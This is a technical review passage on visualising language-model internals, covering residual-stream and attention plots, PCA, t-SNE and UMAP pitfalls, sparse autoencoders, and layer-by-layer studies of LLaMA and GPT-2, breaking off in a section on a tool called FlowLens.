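# Visualising high-dimensional model activations: residual-stream trajectories, attention graphs and three-dimensional navigable views

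## What is recorded inside a language model and how it becomes a picture

Visualising model activations means drawing the numbers that a language model computes between its input and its output. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its activations are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and drawing them is one way to look for structure. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow.

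Researchers mostly draw two things, activations and attention weights. An activation is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that a model computes at one point inside it for one piece of text. An attention weight is a single number that links two positions in the text. There are too many of both to fit on a screen, so whoever makes a picture has to choose what to leave out.

### The residual stream

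A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. In the smallest model in *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, also called blocks. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, which works on each token separately.

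Neither sublayer replaces the vector. Each computes an adjustment of the same length and adds it on. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that arrives from the layer below, and the MLP computes its adjustment after the attention sublayer has added its own. This running vector is the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

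All 32 layers add to a vector in the same space, so a token's successive states can be plotted on one set of axes, and the step from one state to the next is exactly what that layer added. An ordered sequence of these states is a trajectory, which can run across layers for one token or across tokens at one layer.

The raw coordinates make poor axes, so anyone plotting activations has to find better directions first. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that the model behaves as before if the whole space is rotated and every matrix that touches it is rotated to match. A single coordinate therefore has no particular reason to mean anything, and a plot of coordinate 17 against coordinate 302 shows the data along two arbitrary directions.

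McCormick notes in *Patterns and Messages*, a series of posts on transformers, that normalisation steps interrupt the pure addition by rescaling vectors to keep their numbers in a steady range. LLaMA normalises the copy of the stream that enters each sublayer, so the stream itself remains a plain sum. The stream's vectors can therefore grow much longer with depth without giving the sublayers larger inputs. This is a good reason to scale vectors to length one before plotting them, at least when direction is what matters.

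### Attention heads and their patterns

An attention sublayer contains several heads, 32 of them in the smallest LLaMA, which run in parallel and add their outputs independently. For each token, a head computes a query vector and a key vector by multiplying the token's current state by two learned matrices. To find how much token $i$ draws on token $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key and divides it by the square root of the number of dimensions in each vector. It then applies softmax to the scores for all the tokens $i$ can draw on, which are only itself and earlier tokens. This produces positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table of weights for one head on one text is its attention pattern.

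The attention pattern determines which tokens a head takes information from, and separate matrices determine what it copies from them. These matrices turn each source token's state into a vector, which the head scales by the attention weight and adds to the destination token's residual stream. Researchers call the part that sets the pattern the QK circuit (for query and key) and the part that sets the content the OV circuit (for output and value). The pattern is much easier to draw than the content. According to *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it directly, but the content a head moves is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a human can name.

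That probably explains why pictures of attention are so common, and it is also a reason to distrust them. A large attention weight on a token with a short value vector adds little to the attention head's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes this point and adds that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of what a model does.

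### How much there is to draw

A real recording gives an idea of the scale. For their maps of the layers, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, ran the 4,096-dimensional LLaMA over 64 passages from old books, each 2,048 tokens long. They captured the vector at six points in every block: after each of the two normalisations, at the output of the attention sublayer and of the MLP, and in the residual stream after each addition. The count is

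$$64 \times 2{,}048 \times 6 \times 32 = 25{,}165{,}824 \text{ vectors}$$

and, at 4,096 numbers each, about 103 billion numbers. Stored at two bytes apiece they fill some 206 gigabytes. The text behind them is only about as long as one novel. A 4K monitor has 8.3 million pixels, so a plot with one dot per vector would have to fit three dots into every pixel, and it would still show only two of the 4,096 dimensions.

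Attention produces at least as much data. For a single 2,048-token passage, each head has a table of 2,048 × 2,048, or about 4.2 million, weights. A model with 32 heads in each of 32 layers therefore has 4.3 billion weights for one passage. Nearly half of them (49.98 per cent) are zero because tokens cannot attend to later tokens, which leaves 2.1 billion. Ordinary software does not keep these weights. To save memory, Touvron and colleagues trained LLaMA with code that never stores the attention weights and skips the pairs ruled out by this restriction. A researcher who wants the attention patterns has to run the model in a way that stores them.

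A picture cannot show everything recorded inside a model, so some of it has to be left out. One can keep only a few layers, heads or tokens. One can average, for example over passages, which removes the differences between texts and leaves those between positions and layers. Or one can keep all the vectors and reduce their number of dimensions.

### PCA, worked through on four points

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the number of dimensions by finding the directions along which the data vary most and keeping only those. Four points in two dimensions are enough to show the procedure, such as these from an appendix to *Application and development of advanced mathematical tools for population and time series* (2025), a work on pulsar astronomy: (3, 2), (4, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 4).

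Centring comes first. The mean is (2, 2.25), and subtracting it gives (1, −0.25), (2, −0.25), (−1, −1.25) and (−2, 1.75). Next comes the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each variable on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. To get each entry, multiply the centred columns together, add up, and divide by one less than the number of points:

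$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 3.33 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.58 \end{bmatrix}$$

The negative entry means that the second variable tends to fall as the first rises. The third step is to find the eigenvectors of this matrix, the directions that it stretches without turning. Their eigenvalues, the stretching factors, equal the variance of the data along those directions. Here the eigenvalues are 3.79 along (0.91, −0.41) and 1.13 along the perpendicular direction. The last step is to project the points onto the first direction. The dot product of each centred point with (0.91, −0.41) gives its position on a single line, and the four points land at 1.01, 1.92, −0.39 and −2.54. This line accounts for 3.79 / (3.79 + 1.13), or 77 per cent, of the variance.

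The missing 23 per cent is spread unevenly across the points. The point (1, 1) lies 1.60 from the centre of the data but only 0.39 from it on the line, because most of its displacement runs along the direction PCA discarded. This error is characteristic of PCA, because a projection onto perpendicular axes can shrink the distance between two points but never stretch it. Points are therefore at least as far apart in the original data as they look in a PCA plot, and points that look close may be far apart.

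The steps are the same for activations, except that the matrix is 4,096 by 4,096 and the first two or three directions may hold only a modest share of the variance. A plot should include this share. Even a high share doesn't show that the plot includes the directions the model depends on, because PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and a model may depend heavily on a direction along which its activations hardly vary.

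### What t-SNE and UMAP optimise, and what they give up

PCA is linear, so it can rotate and flatten a cloud of points but cannot unroll it. Two nonlinear methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point's near neighbours close, even if this distorts the rest of the geometry.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes how t-SNE works. For every point, t-SNE turns the distances to all other points into probabilities of being its neighbour, which fall off quickly with distance. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. The algorithm then scatters the points on a page, computes similar probabilities from their positions there, and moves the points until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as it can get them. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which heavily penalises placing true neighbours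 far apart but only lightly penalises placing distant points side by side.

If three points have squared distances of 1, 4 and 4, adding 100 to each gives 101, 104 and 104, which makes the points almost equidistant. t-SNE draws the same picture for both sets of distances, because the added constant cancels when t-SNE turns distances into probabilities. Bergam and colleagues use this to prove that for any dataset with well-separated clusters, there is another with arbitrarily weak separation that produces exactly the same t-SNE plots. They also took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about one per cent, and obtained strikingly different pictures. And they proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as lying far from all the others, however extreme an outlier it is. Earlier theory shows that if the data contain tight, well-separated clusters, the plot will show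 them, but clusters in a plot do not establish that the data contain such clusters.

UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced in *UMAP* (2018), first builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours. It weights the links by distance, measured on a local scale so that sparse and dense regions are treated alike. It then looks for a layout on the page whose graph resembles this one, using a mismatch measure (cross-entropy) that also penalises placing unlinked points close together. McInnes and colleagues argue that UMAP preserves more of the large-scale arrangement than t-SNE. They also warn that the axes of a UMAP plot have no specific meaning and that the method can find structure in noise.

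*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reports that both methods are best suited to finding clusters and that PCA is unsuitable for it. It also reports that analysts commonly interpret the gaps between clusters, which neither method preserves. Running the algorithm again is a limited check, because a plot can stay the same and still be misleading. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), clusters and outliers changed from run to run on some datasets, while on others the plots were extremely stable but were fitting noise. Activations sometimes lie along a smooth curve or surface, called a manifold, and Bergam and colleagues cite earlier work in which t-SNE usually failed to reveal such structure. PCA is the safer tool for checking whether a set of activations forms a loop or a line.

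### Features, sparse autoencoders and causal intervention

All three methods compute their layout from the data alone, without using its meaning. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to one recognisable property of the text, such as a mention of a particular bridge. The idea rests on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions. Ferrando and colleagues recount a classic example from word vectors. Subtracting the vector for Spain from the vector for Madrid and adding the one for France gives a result close to Paris, so the difference between Madrid and Spain serves as a "capital of" direction. Models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. A PCA axis will therefore usually mix many features.

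A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network that learns a large dictionary of such directions. Its first half turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and its second half tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength, which pushes the network to use few features for each activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance, so a picture drawn from those features alone can omit up to 35 per cent of it. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features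 were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes how one concept can split across several features, or a specialised feature can absorb a broader one, so an inactive feature does not prove that the information is absent.

A picture of an activation does not show whether the model uses the information in it. The usual test is a causal intervention, which changes or deletes part of an activation, lets the rest of the computation run, and measures how the output changes. In an illustration from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing the output of one MLP with its output from a run on a second prompt changes the model's answer from Italy to France. The replacement can also be an average over many prompts, a vector of zeros, or the result of a run on a noisy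 input, though zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. When researchers edit SAE features, swapping in the rebuilt activation also deletes the reconstruction error, so Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the features to the original activation. Even without these problems, the result can mislead, because later layers sometimes compensate for a deletion and hide the importance of the deleted part, and an edit can open a route to the output that the model was not using before.

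### Visual encodings

Once the numbers are ready, the next step is to choose a visual encoding, the rule that assigns data to position, colour, size, line or motion. Six encodings cover most pictures of activations and attention.

| Encoding | What is on the page | Data it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot | One dot per vector, on two axes | Two dimensions of many vectors, plus a category or the depth of the layer through colour |
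| Connected path | Dots with a line through them in order | One trajectory, or a handful |
| Heat map | A grid of cells whose colour gives a value | An attention pattern, or any quantity by layer and token |
| Node-link graph | Dots for items, lines for relations | A small set of relations, such as the strongest attention weights or the influence of one feature on another |
| Small multiples | One plot repeated with a single thing varied | A row of layers or heads, or a set of dimensions two at a time |
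| Three-dimensional scene | Dots or lines on three axes, from a viewpoint the user can move | Three dimensions at once |

The choice between them often depends on size. The attention pattern of one head on a 2,048-token passage just fits on a large monitor as a heat map with one pixel per weight. A node-link graph of the same pattern would need 2.1 million lines, so the designer has to draw only the weights above some threshold, and a reader who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether two tokens without a line between them have a weak link or none. Size also limits small multiples. A scatterplot matrix, the grid that shows every pair of a set of dimensions, needs 15 plots for six dimensions, 45 for ten and 8.4 million for all 4,096.

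Between layer 10 and layer 11, a token has only one intermediate state in the residual stream, after the attention output is added and before the MLP output is added. A line connecting the two layers' states can look like a route the token followed, but apart from that intermediate state, it shows only their order. Smoothing the line into a curve adds bends that don't correspond to any activations.

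A three-dimensional scene adds one more axis, which could separate two groups or reveal that an apparent ring is a coil. However, near points hide far ones, and on a flat screen the apparent distance between two dots depends on the viewpoint. Rotating the scene helps with both problems, but the viewer must then compare the present view with a remembered one. Researchers have directly tested whether people read such scenes more accurately than flat plots, both on ordinary screens and in virtual-reality headsets.

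## Maps of the residual stream, layer by layer

The most direct way to see how activations change with depth is to record every layer and plot all the vectors on one pair of axes. Ning and colleagues did this for LLaMA and for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. They recorded activations at six points in each block, but their findings are based mostly on the attention and MLP outputs before the model adds them to the residual stream, and on the residual stream after each addition.

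The passages came from PG-19, a collection of books written before 1919. GPT-2 accepts inputs half as long as LLaMA's, so it processed 128 passages of 1,024 tokens to match LLaMA's total of 131,072 tokens.

The maps probably show the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), although Ning and colleagues name GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million. They number the model's blocks from 0 to 11, but GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lists 12 blocks in its default GPT-2 configuration and distributes the smallest version simply as "gpt2". The model's size affects how to read the maps, because several use only blocks 2 to 8, which are in the middle of a 12-block model but near the beginning of a 36-block one.

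### How preparation changes the picture

An unprocessed plot of these vectors would show little except the first token of each passage. In both models, the vector at the first position becomes far longer than the others after a few layers, then shrinks near the last layer. Ning and colleagues used PCA without centring, which weights each vector by the square of its length. If the first vector in a 2,048-token passage were 50 times as long as the rest, it would count 2,500 times as much as any other, and more than the other 2,047 combined. The main axis would point towards it, and the other vectors would cluster near the origin, so Ning and colleagues left the first position out of most of their maps.

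Ning and colleagues also fed each model its entire vocabulary, one token at a time. In LLaMA, the great majority of tokens produced very long vectors when they came first, so the effect does not depend on the special marker that normally opens LLaMA's input. This is odd because LLaMA has no learned position vectors. GPT-2 adds one to each token's embedding, which makes its first token easy to recognise. LLaMA instead uses rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between two tokens and not their positions in the passage. The researchers infer that LLaMA has learned a more complicated way to detect the first position, but they do not identify it.

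Once the first token is removed, the late layers dominate the map because vectors grow longer with depth and jump in length in the last block. Scaling every vector to length one prevents this but discards the differences in length. A post by Guda on the forum LessWrong suggests that this may lose little information, since residual-stream vectors in the models Guda tested varied mostly in direction and very little in length. Ning and colleagues found much more variation in length, perhaps because they compared layers and positions while Guda compared prompts.

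Ning and colleagues skipped the centring step of PCA so that the origin would keep its place in the plot. For the four points in the previous section's example, the main direction was (0.91, −0.41) with centring. Without centring it is (0.72, 0.70), within five degrees of the line from the origin to the mean. The point (0, 4), which was at one end of the centred line, now falls between (1, 1) and (3, 2). When the mean is large compared with the spread, the first axis of uncentred PCA shows what the vectors have in common, and their differences are left to later axes. This is acceptable for checking whether two groups point in different directions from the origin, but it wastes one of the two axes of a flat plot if the groups share a large common component.

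Averaging has the strongest effect. Ning and colleagues computed the PCA axes from all the individual vectors but averaged the vectors before plotting them, because millions of overlapping dots would have been unreadable. Some maps average over passages, while others average over positions, which keeps the differences between passages. If passages vary independently, averaging 64 of them shrinks the random scatter eightfold, so groups that overlap as individual vectors can look separate as averages.

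Each map combines these choices differently:

| Map | Vectors | Preparation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression through the layers | All layers, without the first token | Length one; mean over passages or over positions | PCA |
| Attention against MLP | Sublayer outputs in the middle blocks, without the first token | With and without scaling to length one; mean over passages | PCA |
| Attention against MLP, individual vectors | The same outputs | No averaging | UMAP with cosine distance |
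| Positions | Residual stream in the middle blocks, with the first token | Length one; mean over passages and layers | PCA to six components, drawn as 15 plots |

For LLaMA, the middle blocks are 6 to 27. Ning and colleagues admit that these boundaries are somewhat arbitrary, since they found no clear method for setting them. Before plotting, they used PCA to reduce LLaMA's vectors from 4,096 dimensions to 512, which saves memory and, they report, barely changes the results.

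### Layers and sublayers

In both models the layers appear in order across the map, from early to late. This is the least surprising finding, because each layer only adds to the stream, so neighbouring layers resemble each other unless the additions are very large. PCA can also give an orderly shape to a purely random path, which is a problem for trajectories too. The order confirms that the recording worked and that depth accounts for much of the variation, but it shows little about what any layer does.

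The axes of such a map also need not be the directions that determine the model's output. Each token's score is the dot product of the final vector with that token's row in the model's last matrix. Guda measured the angle between the predicted token's row and the axes along which residual-stream vectors varied most from prompt to prompt. Averaged over the layers, the angle was about 84 to 87 degrees, and it narrowed only somewhat near the last layer. A random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space typically lies about 89 degrees from any given axis, so the predicted token's direction was only slightly closer to the main axes than a random one would be, and a PCA plot would show almost none of it. Guda adds that the winning token depends on how its score compares with all the others, so the model need not store its prediction along that one row.

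Ning and colleagues also plot each sublayer's output separately, rather than the running total. Across the middle blocks of both models, the attention outputs fall in one region and the MLP outputs in another. As far as they know, nobody had documented this separation before.

The separation remains after the vectors are scaled to length one, so it does not come merely from a difference in length between the two kinds of output. It also appears under PCA. Projecting onto perpendicular axes cannot widen a gap, so the averaged vectors are at least as far apart in the full space as they are on the map. Averaging could sharpen a blurred boundary in the PCA map, but the UMAP map uses individual vectors and also shows two regions.

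One mundane explanation for the separation is that each sublayer adds a roughly constant vector whatever the text, and that these vectors differ between attention and MLP sublayers. Averaging over passages would preserve that difference. We cannot tell from the maps whether this is the cause or whether the two kinds of sublayer write different information into the stream. An intervention could help, for instance removing a sublayer's average output and leaving the part that varies with the text.

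### Positions in GPT-2 and LLaMA

To map position, Ning and colleagues averaged over passages and layers, leaving one dot per position. In the LLaMA map, each dot is the mean of 2,816 vectors (64 passages × 22 blocks × 2 states of the stream in each block). They used PCA here because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes.

GPT-2's dots trace a helix, a coil like a spring, which earlier analyses of its position vectors had already found. A simple coil needs only three dimensions, two for the circle and one for the direction of travel. Ning and colleagues kept six components and drew all 15 pairs, and an orderly pattern by position is visible in every one of them, even in the pairs made of the last components. They conclude that the shape extends through many dimensions. A single flat plot would have shown a wave or a loop and given no hint of this, which is a good argument for the grid of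 small plots. (A curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, discussed later, also needs about six dimensions.)

The helix in the maps fairly clearly comes from GPT-2's position vectors. These are learned parameters, so anyone can plot them without running the model on any text, and they also form a helix. The model adds them to the residual stream before the first block, and the maps still show the same kind of shape in the middle blocks.

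LLaMA's pattern is weaker. In pairs of leading components, the earliest positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later positions. In pairs of later components, the tail disappears, leaving only a fairly even cloud, so the pattern may occupy just a few dimensions.

Ning and colleagues could not determine what causes the tail. It might come from rotary encoding, from the way attention averages over a growing number of tokens, or from both. If a head attends equally to all the tokens so far, the 11th token makes up 1/11 of the average, but the 2,001st makes up only 1/2,001 and hardly changes it. Later positions would then bunch together even if the model had no information about position. Researchers can study GPT-2's position vectors apart from the text, but rotary encoding acts only inside the attention heads, where it mixes with the content of the tokens, so plots of the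 resulting vectors cannot isolate its effect.

Ning and colleagues also drew these maps without scaling and without the first token. GPT-2's maps looked nearly identical, and LLaMA's were slightly less clear.

### Repeating the UMAP runs

A peer reviewer questioned the stability of the UMAP maps, and Ning and colleagues responded by running the method repeatedly.

The middle blocks of LLaMA yield about 5.8 million attention and MLP output vectors, too many for UMAP to process. Ning and colleagues therefore fitted UMAP to a random 100,000 of them, then used the fitted model to plot a different 500,000, partly so that the plot would not just reflect quirks of the vectors used for fitting. They used cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors.

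GPT-2's maps barely changed between runs. LLaMA's were mostly stable too, and attention and MLP outputs separated every time. But in three of the six runs that Ning and colleagues show, a few stray points landed so far away that the rest of the map shrank into a small patch, and in one of those runs the problem was severe.

They checked 15 of the 64 passages in one run to find out what the outliers were. The only outlier among the 90,068 vectors from a recipe-book passage was the MLP output of block 20 at the full stop after "Russian Pancakes". Another passage had 137 outliers, all attention outputs of block 19 and nearly all at the vertical bar character. The other 13 passages had none. Full stops and vertical bars also occurred elsewhere without producing outliers.

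The shortest vector in the data had a length of 0.87, against a median of 5.73, so the outliers can't be explained as near-zero vectors, whose direction is almost meaningless. Two outliers from the vertical bars typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, meaning that they pointed much the same way. The recipe outlier and one of the vertical bars had a similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular, yet UMAP placed them practically on top of each other. The activations in that remote cluster were therefore not all similar.

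Fitting on 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 made the problem worse, producing extreme outliers nearly every time. Ning and colleagues wonder whether a few rare vectors trigger the problem whenever the fitting sample includes them. If there were 40 such vectors among the 5.8 million, a random sample of 100,000 would miss all of them about half the time, while a random sample of 500,000 would miss them all only 3 per cent of the time. That fits both observations, but the figure of 40 is a guess, and it does not explain why those vectors would have such an effect. A full day of adjusting UMAP's settings did not get rid of the outliers.

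The repeated runs show that the separation doesn't depend on one random start. UMAP could still introduce the same distortion every time, so the agreement with PCA is better evidence.

### What clusters and distances in these plots are worth

The recipe outlier is a small example of a general problem in how people read t-SNE and UMAP plots. They take clusters to be real groups and the gaps between them to be real differences. Much work from 2025 and 2026 examines how often these readings are wrong.

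Bergam and colleagues measure how well separated a set of clusters is with the silhouette score. For each point, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the average over all points runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for better separation. Suppose that points in the same cluster lie 1 apart and points in different clusters lie 2 apart. The score is then 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance, which leaves the t-SNE plot exactly as it was, turns the distances into 10.05 and 10.20 and the score into 0.015. Bergam and colleagues did the equivalent with real data on gene activity in 2,638 cells. They built an impostor dataset in which the order of each cell's neighbours was the same but the clusters were barely separated, and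 its t-SNE plot was hard to tell from the original. UMAP also drew much the same clusters for both, though it arranged them differently.

A plot can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE correctly showed two clusters. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the clusters in the plot broke up. This happens because, in high dimensions, points in a cloud are closer to its centre than to each other. If each coordinate has a variance of one, two points from the same cloud are about 63 apart (the square root of 4,000), but each is only about 45 from the centre (the square root of 2,000). As long as the two clouds are not too far apart, the added point is the nearest neighbour of almost every other point, and t-SNE pulls the whole dataset towards it. In a PCA plot, the new point appears in the middle. A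 single added point disrupted UMAP less than t-SNE, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

In one test, Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by a vector of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points of this disruptive kind halved the articles' silhouette score in the t-SNE plot. Adding about 1,100 extreme outliers did no damage to the score because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing clusters, but this hides the outliers from anyone looking for them. The researchers placed the disruptive points deliberately, so the test does not show how often such points occur naturally in activations. The result still makes it risky to conclude that a model's activations lack a property just because t-SNE shows no cluster for it.

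The picture also depends on the settings. t-SNE's exaggeration setting changes how strongly points attract each other. According to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), a small value gives more discrete clusters and a larger one emphasises the connections between them, so an analyst can make the same data look separated or connected. Plots can differ even when the settings are the same. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) includes two UMAP plots of one dataset, both made with the default settings. In one plot, points from one class lie in the middle of another class, but in the other plot they lie outside it.

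Anyone who tries several runs or settings and keeps the neatest plot has in effect tested many hypotheses and reported one. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* warns of this and proposes combining many runs into one picture that shows which positions and clusters are reliable. Such a picture would have shown that the positions of LLaMA's outliers change between runs.

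*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers the most practical guidance. Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis and sorted what analysts do with these plots into seven tasks. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding outliers, clusters and a point's neighbours, but not for judging the distance between points or between clusters, the density of a cluster, or the separation between known classes. Bergam and colleagues' results contradict the assessment for outliers, at least for t-SNE. In a sample of 5,050 users from a financial dataset, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent users in with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

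The UMAP map of attention and MLP outputs is used for the last of the unsuitable tasks, because it colours two known classes to show how far they separate. Jeon and colleagues consider PCA appropriate for this task, which is another reason to give the PCA version more weight.

Jeon and colleagues attribute the continued use of the plots in this way to users' limited knowledge. They interviewed 12 researchers who use such methods and eight who study them, and several of the users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as immune to criticism. In 44 per cent of the papers they reviewed, the analysts gave no reason for their choice of method. Irizarry (2024) takes a harder line in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, but still considers UMAP a powerful tool for exploring data.

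Defenders of these plots begin with their value for exploration. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review whose 21 contributors include one of UMAP's inventors, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) compare the plots to microscopes and telescopes. They say a plot can reveal something nobody thought to look for, and give examples from their own work, such as clusters of retracted papers in a large collection of abstracts. Plots also expose duplicated samples and wrong labels. The researchers add that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although they also involve subjective choices and arguably distort the data more, because they usually force it into discrete groups. They think plots are criticised more because a picture convinces people immediately, which they see as both its main virtue and its main danger.

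Bergam and colleagues also concede that the property that lets t-SNE exaggerate clusters may help it filter out noise. Random noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores such an addition. They sampled two clouds of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became more alike, but the t-SNE plots still correctly showed two clusters.

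I find little disagreement about what should happen after the plot.

 de Bodt and colleagues treat a pattern in a plot as a hypothesis that needs a separate test, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise advises experimental validation of anything UMAP turns up. Practice is looser. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found that researchers often use these plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to form them, so the defence covers only part of what people do.

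There is little excuse for skipping the test with activations, because the original vectors are still available. A silhouette score for a random sample of 10,000 of LLaMA's output vectors would measure the separation between attention and MLP outputs in the full space, before UMAP could alter it. The score needs about 50 million distances, which an ordinary computer can calculate quickly.

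## Paths through the layers and through a chain of reasoning

Ning and colleagues' maps show where the layers lie, but they average over many texts, so they don't show any single token's path through the model. Other researchers connect the states of a single token or text in order and study the resulting path.

A layer path follows one token up through the model, so each step is what a sublayer added. A reasoning path stays at one layer and moves through a text token by token or sentence by sentence. Its steps are only differences between neighbouring states, since no part of the model adds them.

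PCA usually turns both kinds of path into smooth curves, which researchers have described as flows, orbits and attractors. It also does this to a path made of random steps, so the smoothness proves very little. Most of the studies also offer other evidence, but its quality varies widely.

### One token in Llama 3.1

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) borrowed their approach from neuroscience, where researchers treat the activity of many neurons as a single moving point. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia passages of 100 to 500 characters and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage, before the attention sublayer and before the MLP in all 32 layers. This gives each passage a path of 64 states, each with 4,096 numbers. Most of their results come from 1,000 passages.

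Some of these results are measured in the full space, so they don't depend on a picture. The steps get longer with depth, most steeply in the last third of the model. Successive states still point in increasingly similar directions, because the vector also gets longer and a step of a given length turns a long vector less than a short one. The MLPs change the vector more than the attention sublayers do.

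To plot the paths, they pooled the states from all passages and layers, centred them and projected them onto the first two PCA components. The 1,000 paths follow much the same curve. An autoencoder that compressed each state to two numbers gave similar paths, which curve in the early layers and then straighten as the steps lengthen.

They also plotted each of the 4,096 coordinates separately, with its value on the horizontal axis and its rate of change from state to state on the vertical axis. On average, a coordinate's path made 10.74 turns over the 64 states, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They compared these paths to unstable periodic orbits, loops that nearby paths drift away from.

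However, a plot of value against slope turns clockwise for almost any data, because the dot moves right when the slope is positive (the upper half of the plot) and left when it is negative (the lower half). Suppose each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution, and the slope is half the difference between the next value and the previous one. Each change of direction then contributes $\sqrt{2}/8$ of a turn on average, so the 62 changes of direction in 64 states make 10.96 turns. The measured 10.74 is therefore about what we would see if every sublayer added a random number to the coordinate. The shuffled control does not reveal this, presumably because shuffling breaks the link between value and slope that random walks also have.

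### Moving the state to a grid of points

A stronger test is to push the state off its path and see whether it comes back. Fernando and Guitchounts laid a grid, typically 10 by 10, over the plane of the first two components. For a grid point $(z_1, z_2)$ they built the vector

$$x = \mu + z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the states and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions of the two components. They put this vector in place of the real state at the input to an attention sublayer, let the model carry on, and drew an arrow for the movement over the next 12 sublayers. They did this at layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31, using one prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that."

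If the normal path attracts nearby states, the arrows should lead back to it. States from layers 7, 15 and 23 returned to it most closely. Those from layer 0 often ended up far away, and those from layer 31 ended up even farther. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the model corrects its own path, although their summary places this behaviour in the lower layers and the grids show it mainly in the middle ones.

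The result at layer 31 is not evidence either way. Layer 31 is the last layer, and only one recorded state follows the replacement, so the model has no chance to recover.

The replacement vectors are a bigger problem. They contain two chosen coordinates and the average values of the other 4,094, which erases any information those dimensions held about the prompt. The arrows therefore show how the model treats 100 artificial states. It would be better to keep the real state and add only a change along $v_1$ and $v_2$, as with edits to SAE features. Some of the apparent recovery may also come from the later steps being longer, which makes a displacement of fixed size look smaller by comparison even if no layer corrects it. Fernando and Guitchounts accept that the method may not capture the response to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from another text.

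### FlowLens

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a PCA tool called FlowLens and describes two different constructions under that name. The first joins a prompt's states from all the layers end to end. For Llama 3.1 8B this makes one vector of 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, so a whole prompt becomes a single dot. Two dots lie close together if the prompts had similar states at every layer. This is useful for comparing prompts, but the plot doesn't show a prompt's path through the layers.

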